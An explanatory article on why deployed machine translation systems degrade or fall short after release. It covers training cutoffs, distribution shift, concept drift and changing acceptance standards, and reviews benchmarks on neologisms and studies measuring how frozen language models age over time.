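# Why machine translation and other deployed AI systems are never finished

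## What does it mean that machine translation is never finished?

Machine translation is the use of software to turn text or speech in one human language into another. It is available in free services such as Google Translate, paid ones such as DeepL, and increasingly in general chatbots. An organisation normally tests a system and starts using it once the translations are good enough. The claim that machine translation is never finished means that work continues after that point. Language and facts change, users ask for more, and somebody has to measure the quality again and fix whatever has got worse. People also use "never finished" to describe faults that have nothing to do with change.

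### How a translation system comes about

Developers train a translation model on a very large collection of text. They stop collecting text at some date, the *training cutoff*, and the training data includes nothing from after that date. Training adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers that determine its output for each input, until the outputs come close to the ones the developers want. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model, which is why engineers call it a *frozen model*. Before release, the developers score the model on a *test set*, a fixed collection of inputs, often by comparing its output with *reference translations*, which human translators usually write.

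*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere built its current translator. Cohere started with its general language model and trained it further in five rounds. In the first two, the model imitated good answers. The third paired the model's flawed drafts with corrected versions and trained it to favor the corrections. In the fourth, another language model graded the translations, and the grades served as rewards. A short fifth round repaired damage that the fourth had done to a few languages. The score on a 2025 test set rose from 71.3% after the first round to 81.8% after the last.

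The final comparison used the 2026 test set from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which came out only after Cohere had finished the model, so no test sentence can have been in the training data. The model scored 83.6 out of 100, against 81.4 for DeepL and 68.2 for Google Translate. Cohere ran the comparison itself, with a language model from OpenAI scoring the translations, and the paper discloses that its lead author helps to organise WMT. Even taken at face value, the scores apply only to the summer of 2026.

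North Small Translate is a language model that its developers specialised for translation. The older, dedicated kind of system is built only for translation. Its developers train it on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. An encoder converts the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder produces the translation from them, with a tag specifying the output language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that researchers have extended this design to hundreds of languages. A general language model is trained on all kinds of text, and users ask for a translation in words.

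According to research reviewed in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), dedicated systems tend to use the level of formality most common in their training data and often translate idioms word for word, while a few examples in the request are enough to steer a language model. The same review, like *Omnilingual MT*, reports that language models lag behind dedicated systems in languages with little digital text, but that finding rests on studies from 2023 and 2024 and looks dated. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested translation between Chinese and 64 such languages, in both directions. The general model Qwen3.8-Max scored 91.4 out of 100, and the commercial service Microsoft Translator scored 76.4. One of the two automatic judges was an older Qwen model, which could bias the scores, but the gap was still almost 12 points according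 to a separate judge from OpenAI.

The two kinds of system are more alike in upkeep than they look, because the parameters of both are fixed once they are in use. A user of a language model can add a new word and its translation to the request, or attach a *glossary*, a list of terms with their required translations. Neither changes the parameters, and somebody has to maintain the glossary.

### Never solved, come undone, or grown

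*NiuTrans.LMT* (2025), which presents another translator built on a language model, includes a mistake by its own system. The Chinese source sentence is about laboratory mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. The system's translation describes mice that "have never had diabetes but were given the disease". No word in the sentence is new, and nothing about mice or diabetes had changed since the training cutoff, so outdated training data does not explain the error. When people call translation unfinished because of errors like this, they mean that the task was never solved.

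A good deal of evidence supports that claim. The Hunyuan team examined its previous model's output on 5,000 samples from real use and found at least one accuracy issue in 56.0% of the translations, and something left out or added in 21.2%. The 56.0% figure is probably not one to rely on heavily, because automatic judges look for the issues, the figure counts minor and serious errors alike, and a company presenting a new model has little reason to make the old one look good. The new model reduces omissions and additions by 74%, which still leaves them in about 5 or 6 translations out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues had human annotators check a strong system on the 2026 WMT test in nine widely spoken languages, and they marked a major error in 24.0% of the segments, which were mostly paragraphs.

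The second claim is that *a solved task is no longer solved*, because the system handles what people send it now less well than it handled what they sent at release. This loss is called *ageing* when it happens because the training data is receding into the past. Showing it requires testing the same frozen system, by the same standard, on representative text from two dates. Kocmi and colleagues come close, since their annotators had also checked that system on the WMT test of 2024, where only 15.8% of segments contained a major error. They attribute the rise from 15.8% to 24.0% to the 2024 texts being much easier, rather than to two years of ageing, and they warn that the annotators and some details of the rating tool differed between the two rounds. The results for individual languages don't look like ageing either, since the share of segments with a major error fell from 29.9% to 19.3%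 in Korean and hardly changed in Italian. The comparison does show that whether a task counts as "solved" depends on the texts used to test it. After only its first round of training, Cohere's model translated over 90% of its training documents without a major error.

Another claim is that the task itself has grown. Manyika (2026), in *AI for everyone in every language*, writes that Google is "moving beyond traditional text translation", and MacRumors' *Google Translate iOS App Gets Real-Time Headphone Translation* (2026) reports live speech translation through ordinary wireless headphones in more than 70 languages. Tencent's family of models went from 38 languages to 102 in one generation. On the 64 added languages, paired with Chinese, the previous model scored 63.9 and the new one 91.5. The lower score does not mean the old model had decayed, since Tencent had not built it for those languages.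 Users also want translators to handle more kinds of text. Game studios need every placeholder (the slot where the game inserts a player's name, for instance) to survive translation, because a single broken tag can break the game client. People who photograph a menu or a sign want the translator to guess what the text-recognition software misread.

Of these three claims, only the claim that solved tasks become unsolved implies that a system gets worse even when nobody changes it or asks more of it. A sceptic can accept the other two and still doubt that a finished translator needs upkeep. An unsolved task may need only one better model. If the task has grown, users want something new, but the system may still do the original task as well as ever. In practice, all three problems lead to the same complaint, that the translations are bad, and a single error rate cannot distinguish them.

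### Splitting the change since release

Some notation helps here. Let *f* be the frozen system, *x* an input and *y* its right answer. In translation *y* is best understood as the whole set of renderings that are correct at the time, since a sentence rarely has only one. Let ℓₜ be the loss at time *t*, a rule that assigns each output a penalty; in the simplest case it is 1 if users count the output as an error and 0 if they do not. Release is time 0. The risk at time *t* is the average loss over the inputs and right answers of that time:

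Rₜ = Eₜ[ ℓₜ( f(x), y ) ]

Here Eₜ means the average over the data of time *t*. The loss carries a date because the *acceptance standard*, the rule by which users or judges decide whether an output counts as an error, can change too. Now judge today's data by the rule that held at release, and add and subtract the result:

Rₜ − R₀ = { Eₜ[ℓ₀] − E₀[ℓ₀] } + Eₜ[ ℓₜ − ℓ₀ ]

The system *f* is the same throughout. In the braces, the old rule stays fixed while the data change, so this part measures the effect of *distribution shift*, a difference between test time and later use in the inputs or their right answers. In the remaining term, the data stay fixed while the rule changes, so it measures the effect of the changed acceptance standard.

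Distribution shift covers two kinds of change, because the joint distribution of inputs and answers is a product, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x), and either factor can change. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting such changes, uses *concept drift* only for a change in P(y | x), which means that the same input now has a different right answer. For example, if a ministry changes its official English name, last year's translation of a sentence that mentions the ministry is now wrong. If only P(x) changes, people send different sentences, but the right translation of each old sentence stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this "pure covariate drift". However, the survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) follows a growing number of publications in using "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, so a paper that reports it may have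 found only that people send different sentences.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to divide the contents of the braces further. It deals with moves between any two populations, for example a model that developers train on data from West Virginia and then use in Maryland, but dates work equally well. Write r₀(x) for the average old-rule loss on input *x* given the right answers at release, and rₜ(x) for the same given today's. Choose a common distribution of inputs *s* on which to compare the two. Then

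Eₜ[ℓ₀] − E₀[ℓ₀] = { Eₛ[r₀] − E₀[r₀] } + { Eₛ[rₜ] − Eₛ[r₀] } + { Eₜ[rₜ] − Eₛ[rₜ] }

The term in the middle braces compares old and new answers on the same inputs, which gives the share due to concept drift. The outer two terms come from the change in what people send. The common distribution is necessary because no one could have measured r₀(x) for a sentence with a word that did not exist at release.

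Any of these quantities can be zero or negative. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) stresses that many distribution shifts do not affect a model's performance and that some improve it. If users begin to send a translator shorter, plainer sentences, its risk may well fall. Evidence that the data have shifted is therefore not enough to show that quality has dropped.

The border between concept drift and a changed standard is partly a convention. If *y* is defined to include everything users want, a new demand for polite forms is concept drift too. A workable test is to imagine a good human translator who still has the instructions from release day. If this translator would write something different today, the right answer has changed, which is concept drift. If the translator would change the translation only when given new instructions, the standard has changed. WMT's 2026 rules are a real case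 of a changed standard. They count it as a translation error when a system ignores an instruction, such as one to write formally.

Growth of the task does not need a separate term. When users start sending Northern Sámi or photographed menus, these new inputs count as distribution shift. A new requirement on the output for old inputs counts as a changed standard. If an operator declines the new work, it does not enter the average.

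Even on a single day, the standard varies somewhat between annotators. When the Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same translations from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. An estimate of Rₜ from different annotators can therefore differ from R₀ even if the data and the official rule have not changed.

### An invented example

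The following numbers are invented. A company releases a translator that gets 5% of sentences wrong. A year later 4% of the sentences that users send contain a term that did not exist at release, and the system fails on half of those. On the other 96% it does as well as ever. By the old standard the error rate is now

0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 50% = 4.8% + 2.0% = 6.8%

Users then begin to count wrong formality, which they had previously accepted, as an error. It affects a further 3% of sentences that had no other error, so the error rate rises to 9.8%. The system has not changed since release, but its error rate has risen by 4.8 percentage points, 1.8 from distribution shift and 3.0 from the changed acceptance standard.

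This example involves no concept drift, because the new term brought new sentences but did not change the correct translation of any old sentence. If the 4% had contained an old word whose correct translation had changed, the arithmetic would be the same, but the 1.8 points would be due to concept drift.

If the company reruns its release test with the old sentences, references and standard, it will get 5% again. Suppose it also adds the new terms to a glossary, and sentences with a new term then fail no more often than others. The system is then back at 5% by the release-day standard, but its users still see 8% because the glossary doesn't change the formality of the translations.

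The order of the calculation can affect how much of the decline is attributed to each cause. Suppose formality had been wrong in only 2% of otherwise correct sentences at release, and the company applies the new standard to the release data first. The standard then accounts for 2.0 points and the shift for 2.8. The total is 4.8 points in either order, but anyone who reports how much of a decline comes from changing language should state which of the two they held fixed.

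## How do changes in language and the world break a translation?

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, made a famous early argument that machine translation would stay unfinished for reasons unrelated to change. In the paper's example, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator will almost always need a different word for each. Readers pick the playpen without thinking because they know roughly how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make that choice, since dictionaries and grammars don't contain that knowledge.

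Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge to the text. A machine could process the whole book and still have no information about the size of a toy box. His colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine that knowledge. He dismissed such a "universal encyclopedia" as "utterly chimerical", because there is no end to what people know. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, and works out such facts when needed. He conceded that sentences like his might be rare and that a whole article might contain none, but argued that as long as some occur, a human has to revise the output.

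The premise that machines must be able to process meaning, as Nirenburg (1995) summarises it, has held up better than the prediction. Developers eventually supplied something like the encyclopedia by training models on vast amounts of text. (Translating the pen sentence correctly would prove little today, since people have been quoting it for decades.) But if choosing the right translation takes knowledge of the world, that knowledge has to be up to date, and the text a model is trained on, like an encyclopedia, stops at a certain date.

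*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) includes the verb "ice", which means to block an electric car charging spot with a petrol or diesel car. Translating "Both chargers were iced" correctly depends on knowing that charging spots exist and that other cars block them, just as translating the pen sentence depends on knowing the size of a toy box. A model whose training data predate this use of the word would probably write that the chargers had frozen over, and in winter nobody would suspect a mistake.

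### What the model does with something new

A translation model can process words it has never seen. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or word fragments from a list its developers fixed before training, and software called a tokenizer builds any unfamiliar word from several of them. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three types of *neologism*, a newly coined word or an old word with a new meaning. Some, like "longcovid", name a new concept. Others, like "doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news online for too long, combine parts of existing words. The third type, which includes "ice", consists of old words with new senses. The tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA models split words for new concepts into the smallest fragments, at 2.4 characters per token, compared with 3.0 for the combinations and 3.2 for the old words.

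Human annotators found the highest share of good translations among the most fragmented words, and the lowest among old words with new senses. This may be partly because many of the new concepts came from the pandemic, which people wrote about constantly. Still, a fragmented word seems to do less harm than a familiar-looking one that already has a common meaning.

Readers notice some of the resulting errors much more easily than others. If the model copies an English word into a Chinese sentence, anyone can see it. A literal translation often sounds odd. One system turned "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization" into Chinese that means roughly "doom rolling in the decline of civilization", where the human translator wrote about scrolling through negative news. An omission is harder to spot because the sentence may read well without the missing part.

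Errors are hardest to notice when a model substitutes an older or more obvious sense of a term. Zheng and colleagues asked models to define "angel shot", a code that bar customers use to tell the bartender they are not safe. One model described a cocktail of whiskey and cream, served in a shot glass. A translation based on that reading would be fluent, but it would hide a call for help. Bar-Hillel had warned of this kind of error, which he called "meaningful but wrong", when writing about glossaries that give each word a single translation within a subject, such as chemistry. Because that translation is nearly always right, the human reviser has no reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

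*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports that in Korean, too, an acronym can be mistaken for an established word of the same form. Its example is the Korean for "TACO trade", which looks like a reference to the food but comes from a stock-market joke that President Trump always chickens out of his tariff threats. The paper also lists a term for economically inactive young people that literally means "rested youth", which an English reader of a news story would probably take to mean young people who had slept well.

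New names cause similar problems. Koreans call one law the "yellow-envelope act", and a literal translation doesn't tell a reader abroad what the law is about. A change to an existing name is concept drift in the strict sense, because a translation that used to be right can become wrong. In 2022 the United Nations switched from "Turkey" to "Türkiye" at the request of the Turkish government, and the World Health Organization recommended "mpox" as the new name for monkeypox. A model trained mostly on older text will tend to write the old names. Readers will understand them, and many newspapers would still print "Turkey", but it is now an error in a UN document.

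Spelling and forms of address change in the same way. The Associated Press moved from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" in 2019. West Germany's interior ministry dropped "Fräulein", the old word for "Miss", from official language in 1972, but the word is common in German books from before then, and a model may learn it from them. Only readers who know the current form will notice an outdated one, but they will notice it at once and may take it for rudeness or a political statement.

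It is hard to say how often translators make this last group of errors. Zheng and colleagues removed names from their collection, although they cite several earlier studies in which models did worse on new names. The large Korean collections also leave out proper nouns or official names. The numbers that follow therefore mostly cover ordinary vocabulary.

### One new word in a sentence

Zheng and colleagues collected 2,505 English neologisms, most of which emerged between 2020 and 2023. They counted words in monthly dumps of Reddit, used Google search statistics to keep those that had recently become more popular, and picked out 1,005 real neologisms by hand. For phrases, they searched news headlines for patterns such as "___: What is it?" and kept 1,100. The remaining 400 came from a bot that posts words when the *New York Times* first uses them and a collection of slang dictionary entries.

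The main translation experiment used 100 sentences that each contained a neologism, plus a second version of each with a common word in its place. Several systems translated both versions from English into Chinese, and humans judged the results. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Bing and DeepL got between 34% and 47% of the original sentences right, compared with 67% to 73% of the versions with the common word. Across all the systems, a single new word reduced translation quality by 43% on average.

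That is a large effect, but only part of it can be due to the training cutoff. The replacement words are not exact synonyms, because a new word usually fills a gap where no short synonym exists. They are also more common than the neologisms, and probably less slangy. The systems also did worse on neologisms from before 2020 than on the replacement words, even though texts containing those neologisms had been around for years. But the newest neologisms had the lowest rates of good translations, which is evidence for an effect of time. All these systems are at least two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current systems perform.

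Knowing the word was not enough to translate it well either. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the same 100 neologisms by asking it to choose the right word for a gap in a text, define the word, and judge whether a definition was correct. It passed all three tests for 64 of the words but translated only 34 of those well. It translated 12 of the other 36 well. Chinese often has no established equivalent for a new English word, so the translator has to rephrase the sentence, which takes more than knowing the definition.

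Automatic scoring didn't catch the errors reliably. Of all the metrics in the experiment, COMETKiwi agreed best with the human judgments. It does *quality estimation*, which means predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. Its scores on these sentences had a correlation of 0.49 with the human judgments, compared with an average of 0.63 across five language pairs in a 2023 WMT evaluation.

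### Which words do current models know?

Two Korean studies from 2026 test much newer models, though not on translation. They mostly ask a model to define words or fill a gap with the right word, which shows whether it has the knowledge that a translation would need.

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started from Korean newspapers published between 2020 and 2024, in which software found over 1.6 million forms missing from the standard dictionary. Almost all were fragments, misspellings or failed analyses, and lexicographers kept 1,269. They added 516 more by searching for phrases such as "a neologism called X". The paper then ran four tests on nine models using the resulting 1,785 words.

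OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best overall. It chose the right neologism for a gap in a news sentence 66% of the time, against an average of 47% for all nine models. In a harder test, models had to identify the words behind neologisms like *danmato*, which combines the Korean for "sweet" with "tomato". GPT-5.4 scored just under 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous answers. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on subsets of both tests. GPT-5.4 was stronger at writing definitions, which another language model rated 7.5 out of 10, or 8.7 when GPT-5.4 also saw the word in a sentence. A lexicographer who checked 250 of these definitions was slightly stricter.

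The models' definitions got worse the more recently a word had appeared, but the decline was smaller when the models saw an example sentence. Most of the nine models came out after most of the words did, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly partly because new words are rare.

Kim and colleagues designed KoAGE to separate these explanations. They used software and language models to collect 4,271 Korean neologisms from newspapers, chats, video comments and web searches, and recorded the year of each word's earliest known use. A human checker agreed that 95.5% of a sample were real neologisms. They tested 21 models with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026 and reported results separately for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

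The 13 proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of the later ones. When given one sentence that used the word, they correctly defined 51.7% of the earlier words and 31.2% of the later ones. The second pair of figures is more relevant to translation, since translators normally see words in sentences. But the models could answer "don't know" and were instructed not to guess. A translation system rarely has that option, so a gap in its knowledge is more likely to cause a wrong translation.

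### Recent words are known less well, even before the cutoff

KoAGE shows that the share of words a model can define falls gradually as the words get newer, rather than staying level until the model's cutoff and then dropping to zero. The table gives the percentage of words that three models could define without an example sentence, by the year each word was first recorded. All the words come from lexicographers' reports.

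| Model and training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, February 2026 | 71 | 60 | 62 | 46 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, January 2026 | 59 | 40 | 42 | 35 | 28 |
| Solar Pro 4, February 2026 | 48 | 35 | 31 | 21 | 14 |

Every word in the table is at least a year older than the cutoffs of all three models, but they got far fewer of the 2024 words right than the 2020 words. Results are worse for words from the cutoff year itself. Kim and colleagues highlight five models that defined between 13% and 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. Others defined fewer, and Solar Pro 4 defined about 1%.

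Older words got better definitions even after Kim and colleagues accounted for people having had more time to write about them. The researchers counted how many documents in their own collection mentioned each word up to the model's cutoff year. The median was 14 documents for words at least five years old at the cutoff and 6 for words no more than a year old. Words with more mentions did tend to get better definitions, but in a statistical model that included both mentions and age, each additional year of age still added 3.5 percentage points.

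A word that appeared just before the cutoff is at a disadvantage even against an older word that is equally rare in the collection. I would not read too much into the exact size of this effect, because the collection is a stand-in for training data that the companies don't publish, and most of it ends in 2024. The apparent effect of a word's age may also come partly from mentions that the count missed.

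Models can work out the meanings of some words coined after their training cutoffs. Kim and colleagues rated each word's transparency, or how easily its parts reveal its meaning. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the most transparent words from after their cutoffs, but only 1.9% of the least transparent. A reader can roughly guess what "highball tribe" refers to, for example. *Gapbunssa*, a word for a sudden awkward silence, takes one syllable from each of three words, so it is hard to guess without already knowing those words. The large difference suggests that the models inferred meanings rather than learning them from later text that had leaked into their training data.

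The same inference can also go wrong. Kim and colleagues describe an abbreviation that happens to split into two existing Korean words, which led to a plausible but false reading. The output looks equally confident whether the guess is right or wrong.

### What a stated cutoff date means

Developers often publish a single cutoff date for a model, but operators can't rely on the model being current up to that date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date that its demonstrated knowledge of that source corresponds to. They estimate it by testing the model on versions of the same material from different dates and seeing which version it matches, so they don't need access to the training data. The effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported ones, and the same model could have different ones for different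 sources.

This makes sense because developers collect text by copying the web, and a copy made in January consists mostly of older text. A translator with a stated cutoff of January 2026 might be fairly current on sports news but two years behind on the names of government agencies.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) adds that models also learn from instructions and human preferences, and that these data have their own dates. If a developer publishes no cutoff, the release date of a downloadable model is the latest possible date for its training data. The release date is a less reliable limit for a model available only through a company's servers. Kim and colleagues had to use release dates for nine of their 21 models.

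A translation model that works without outside help has no information from after its stated cutoff date, but it may also lack information from before it. The KoAGE results suggest that these earlier gaps are largest in the last year or two before the cutoff. An operator who adds new terms to a glossary only from the cutoff date onwards will therefore start too late.

### Slang, and words that nobody has used

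Slang changes especially fast, and several recent studies test translation on it. Ishita and Mamidi (2025), in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, collected the slang of people born since 2010 and tested four systems on it, including Google Translate and DeepSeek v3. They found extreme shortening, new senses from online culture, and words that move from one part of speech to another. Shortening and new senses also gave models the most trouble in the Korean and English studies.

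Good tests of this kind are scarce, according to Zhao, Xie and colleagues in *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026), because annotators have to know both languages and the slang of a particular platform, and because standard scoring programs often fail to register non-standard expressions. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) avoids part of the problem by drawing on public sites such as Moegirlpedia, a Chinese wiki. Kim and colleagues report that it covers 4,759 Chinese neologisms. However, any fixed list of real words gets easier as newer models train on text that contains them, as Zheng and colleagues expected would happen to their own list.

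One way around this is to invent the slang. This year's WMT conference programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes Eric Bennett's paper "Synthetic Slang Generation for Benchmarking Machine Translation". A newly invented word can't be in any model's training data, whatever the model's effective cutoff, but invented slang may not resemble real slang. Wu and Sun's *How do Language Models Generate Slang* compares slang from humans and machines for a related reason, since a model that misrepresents how slang works will also be unreliable at interpreting it.

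In KoAGE, Kim and colleagues also had models coin words. When a single model was given a description of a concept and asked to name it, only 7% of its names were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the names Koreans had actually coined. Abbreviations are also the hardest words for models to define, so a test made of these invented words would probably be too easy. However, the experiment covered only 25 concepts, and the share of abbreviations depended heavily on the method. When four copies of a model chatted as a group and had been told about common ways of forming Korean words, 32% of the names they settled on were abbreviations.

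## How fast does a model lose quality when it is not updated?

Most sentences contain no new words, so poor results on neologisms don't show how much worse a frozen translator gets overall. To measure the overall decline, researchers can score the same model on text from successive years, but some years' texts are harder than others, as Kocmi and colleagues concluded about the WMT tests of 2024 and 2026. A falling score can therefore mean that the model is outdated, the texts are harder, or both.

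### Separating age from difficulty

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by training several models that differ only in the dates of their training data, and then testing every model on every period. Write E(s,t) for the error rate of a model with training cutoff *s* on text from period *t*. The *ageing gap* is how much worse the old model does than a model whose training data reach the test period:

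A(s,t) = E(s,t) − E(t,t)

Both models process the same texts, so a year of harder texts raises both error rates, and the effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Training data up to | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| 2023 | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| 2024 | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The 2022 model's error rate, shown in the top row, depends on how hard each year's texts are as well as on the model's age. It rises by 5 points in 2023 and then partly recovers in 2024. The up-to-date model gets 13% of the 2023 texts wrong, which is 2 points better than the old model, so only 2 of the 5 points are due to age. The 2024 texts are easier, and the up-to-date model gets only 8% of them wrong. The old model's error rate also falls that year, but the gap between the two models doubles to 4 points.

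In general, the raw change in a model's error rate has two parts:

E(s,t) − E(s,s) = A(s,t) + { E(t,t) − E(s,s) }

For the 2022 model in 2024, this gives 2 = 4 + (−2). The term in braces is the change in difficulty, measured by models that are up to date in each period. Users experience the raw change on the left. An operator could recover the ageing gap with newer training data.

Comparing an older model with a newer one is fair only if both have the same design and the same amount of training data, the acceptance standard stays fixed, and the newer model has not seen the test texts. The comparison also requires training a separate model for every period, which is why most careful experiments use small models.

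### Language models up to two years out of date

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss of quality in language models that predict each word of a text from the words before it. It scored the models by *perplexity*, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

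"Mind the Gap" (2021) tested a model with 287 million parameters, trained on text up to September 2017, on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. A control model had the same design and the same amount of training data, but its data included documents from 2018 and 2019 that were not in the test. On English news from the WMT collection, the old model had a perplexity of 22.45, 6.3% worse than the control's 21.11. It was 7.9% worse on abstracts of scientific papers and 16.0% worse on a larger news collection. The gap grew over the test months in all three collections.

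These percentages are a poor guide to how fast each kind of text changes. A more up-to-date control produces a larger gap, so A(s,t) depends on the new model as well as the old one. For the WMT news, only 6.3% of the control's training data came from the two test years, compared with 34.8% for the larger news collection.

For German news from WMT, the difference was 15.2%, more than twice the English figure. The increase over time was especially large for proper nouns and for words that the old model's tokenizer split into many pieces. In another English experiment, the researchers trained 11 models on equal amounts of data, moving the training period back in six-month steps to September 2012. The earlier the training data ended, the higher the perplexity on the 2018 and 2019 texts.

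Predictions of proper nouns and numbers got worse fastest, and predictions worsened more on text about politics and sport than on text about lifestyle. Another test looked at 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were frequent in the test documents but absent or much rarer in the training data. The old model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall figure. It was 695 the first time one of them appeared in a document but 76 the second time, provided the first was still within the text the model could process, because the model could then copy the word.

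A larger model did not lose quality more slowly. The model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity than the one with 287 million, but its perplexity rose over time at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller, up-to-date model did better than the larger, old one. This is fairly weak evidence about today's models, which are far larger than either.

Lazaridou and colleagues then tested models on questions with and without a supplied text. When they asked who held a given government office in 2019 and supplied no text, accuracy fell substantially the further the training data ended from 2019. They also gave models a 2009 news article and asked questions that it answered. Models trained up to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same on these as models trained up to the end of 2009.

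### Eight tasks, from tweets to restaurant reviews

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues tested whether ageing affects how well models do practical tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021). They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on labelled examples from one period at a time. They kept each test set fixed and varied the training period, so that differences in difficulty between test sets could not distort the results. They ran more than 500 experiments in all.

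The table covers six of the eight tasks and leaves out two that used scientific papers and covered longer spans. "Old" means the first period in a dataset and "new" means the last, five or six years later. Scores are out of 100, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Task | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text | Raw fall | Ageing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
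| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 43.0 | 29.6 |
| Publisher of a news article | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| Summarising news | 36.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Main framing of a news article | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Star rating of a review | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The raw fall and the ageing gap often differ a lot. For summaries, more than half of the fall remains even with new training data, probably because the later articles were harder to summarise. In the framing task, a model decides whether an article treats its subject mainly as a matter of, say, gun control. The old model hardly got worse at this, but a new model scored over 7 points higher.

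Luu and colleagues measured how many points each task lost, on average, for each year between the training and test data. The loss was 7.7 points for political party, about 5.5 for publisher, 1.4 for summaries, about 1 for framing and for types of name, and 0.3 for reviews. These figures depend somewhat on how they divided the data into periods. Quality can fall at very different rates on the same kind of text, since political party and types of name are both tasks on tweets.

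The political task is an extreme case and a poor guide to translation. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so an old model had learned an outdated balance between the parties as well as outdated topics. A model trained on 2020 tweets also did poorly on tweets from 2015, scoring only 45.8. The loss therefore comes from the mismatch in dates between training and test text, and newer training data can make a model worse at older text.

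Summarising is the closest of these tasks to translation, because the model writes text that people compare with a human version. A loss of 1.4 points a year is larger than the gap between first and third place on that task's public ranking, which was no more than one point. The experiment probably overstates the loss in practice, because each model learned its task from a single period. Developers normally keep old examples and add new ones, and Luu and colleagues expected models trained that way to do well.

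### Why other researchers found little deterioration

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, asked whether a deployed model's scores go down. They chose four English tasks in which the right answer to an input doesn't change over time: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, telling positive from negative product reviews, and assigning newspaper articles to sections. For each task, they trained models on each period except the last and tested each model on all later periods.

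They found that scores often did not fall. With RoBERTa, the newest of the language models they used as a starting point, a system trained to find names in tweets from 2014 scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. On reviews, the score of a system trained on the earliest data rose from 69.9 in the first test period to 73.9 in the last, 12 years later. Scores fell from 84.2 to 78.2 on newspaper sections and from 97.5 to 94.4 on capital letters. Across all the training periods, the only statistically significant decline from the first test period was on newspaper sections. The improvement on reviews was also significant.

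Newer training data helped in all four tasks. On the 2019 tweets, a system trained on data from 2018 scored 80.0, 2.2 points more than one trained on data from 2014. The newest system beat the oldest by 1.2 points for capital letters, 5.0 for reviews and 8.4 for newspaper sections.

So the two groups of researchers don't contradict each other. Agarwal and Nenkova measured deterioration, which is the raw change in the equation above, while Lazaridou, Luu and their colleagues measured the ageing gap. If later texts are easier, the raw change can be zero, or even an improvement, while the gap keeps growing. That seems to have happened with the tweets, since every RoBERTa system scored about ten points higher on those from 2019 than on those from 2018, whatever year its training data came from.

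Each group also had good reasons to avoid the other's design. Luu and colleagues kept the test set fixed because test sets from different years differ in difficulty. Agarwal and Nenkova replied, in effect, that a fixed test set shows only whether retraining would help, not whether a system in use has got worse. They also warned that a single test year may be unusual. For example, tweets from 2018 were longer and contained more names because Twitter had raised its character limit in late 2017. An operator needs the raw change to check whether a system still meets the quality promised to customers, and the gap to decide whether to pay for new training data.

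Some of the remaining disagreement arises because some models were built on a language model and others were not. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained models on labelled examples alone, the score for finding names fell from 21.8 to 10.1 between 2015 and 2019. Many older studies that reported steep declines also used systems that had not first learned from a large body of text. A model that has done so depends less on the particular words in its labelled examples.

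They also found that larger models generally deteriorated less, unlike Lazaridou and colleagues. Perplexity is sensitive to every word in a text, whereas a model can put an article in the right newspaper section without recognising half the names in it. A large model might therefore deteriorate as fast as a small one when measured by perplexity, but more slowly on a simple task.

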